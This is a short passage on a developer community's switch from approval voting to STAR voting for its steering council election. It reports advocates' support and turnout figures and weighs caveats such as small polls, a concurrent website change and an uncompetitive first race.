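STAR Voting, the website of the method's advocates, reports that 92% of 51 core developers supported the change to STAR, exceeding the required two-thirds majority. Turnout in the first STAR election was 70%, similar to earlier elections. In a later poll of 30 developers, 87% said they preferred the experience of STAR to approval voting, and 10% had no preference.

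These figures are good evidence that people who know approval voting can still want more detail. They also show that a rating ballot doesn't have to reduce turnout, at least among programmers. But the polls were small, and the developers changed their voting website at the same time as their ballot. None of the 30 preferred the old website, so some of the enthusiasm for STAR may have been for the new website. Switching also took work, because the old website couldn't run a STAR election and the new one needed an added feature to let voters change their ballots.

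The election was also an easy first test, with six candidates for five seats, compared with eight candidates in each of the previous three years (hugovk, 2025, *Steering Council election*). STAR Voting acknowledges that it wasn't very competitive and that almost any method would probably have elected the same people. The developers still found the ballot more satisfying.
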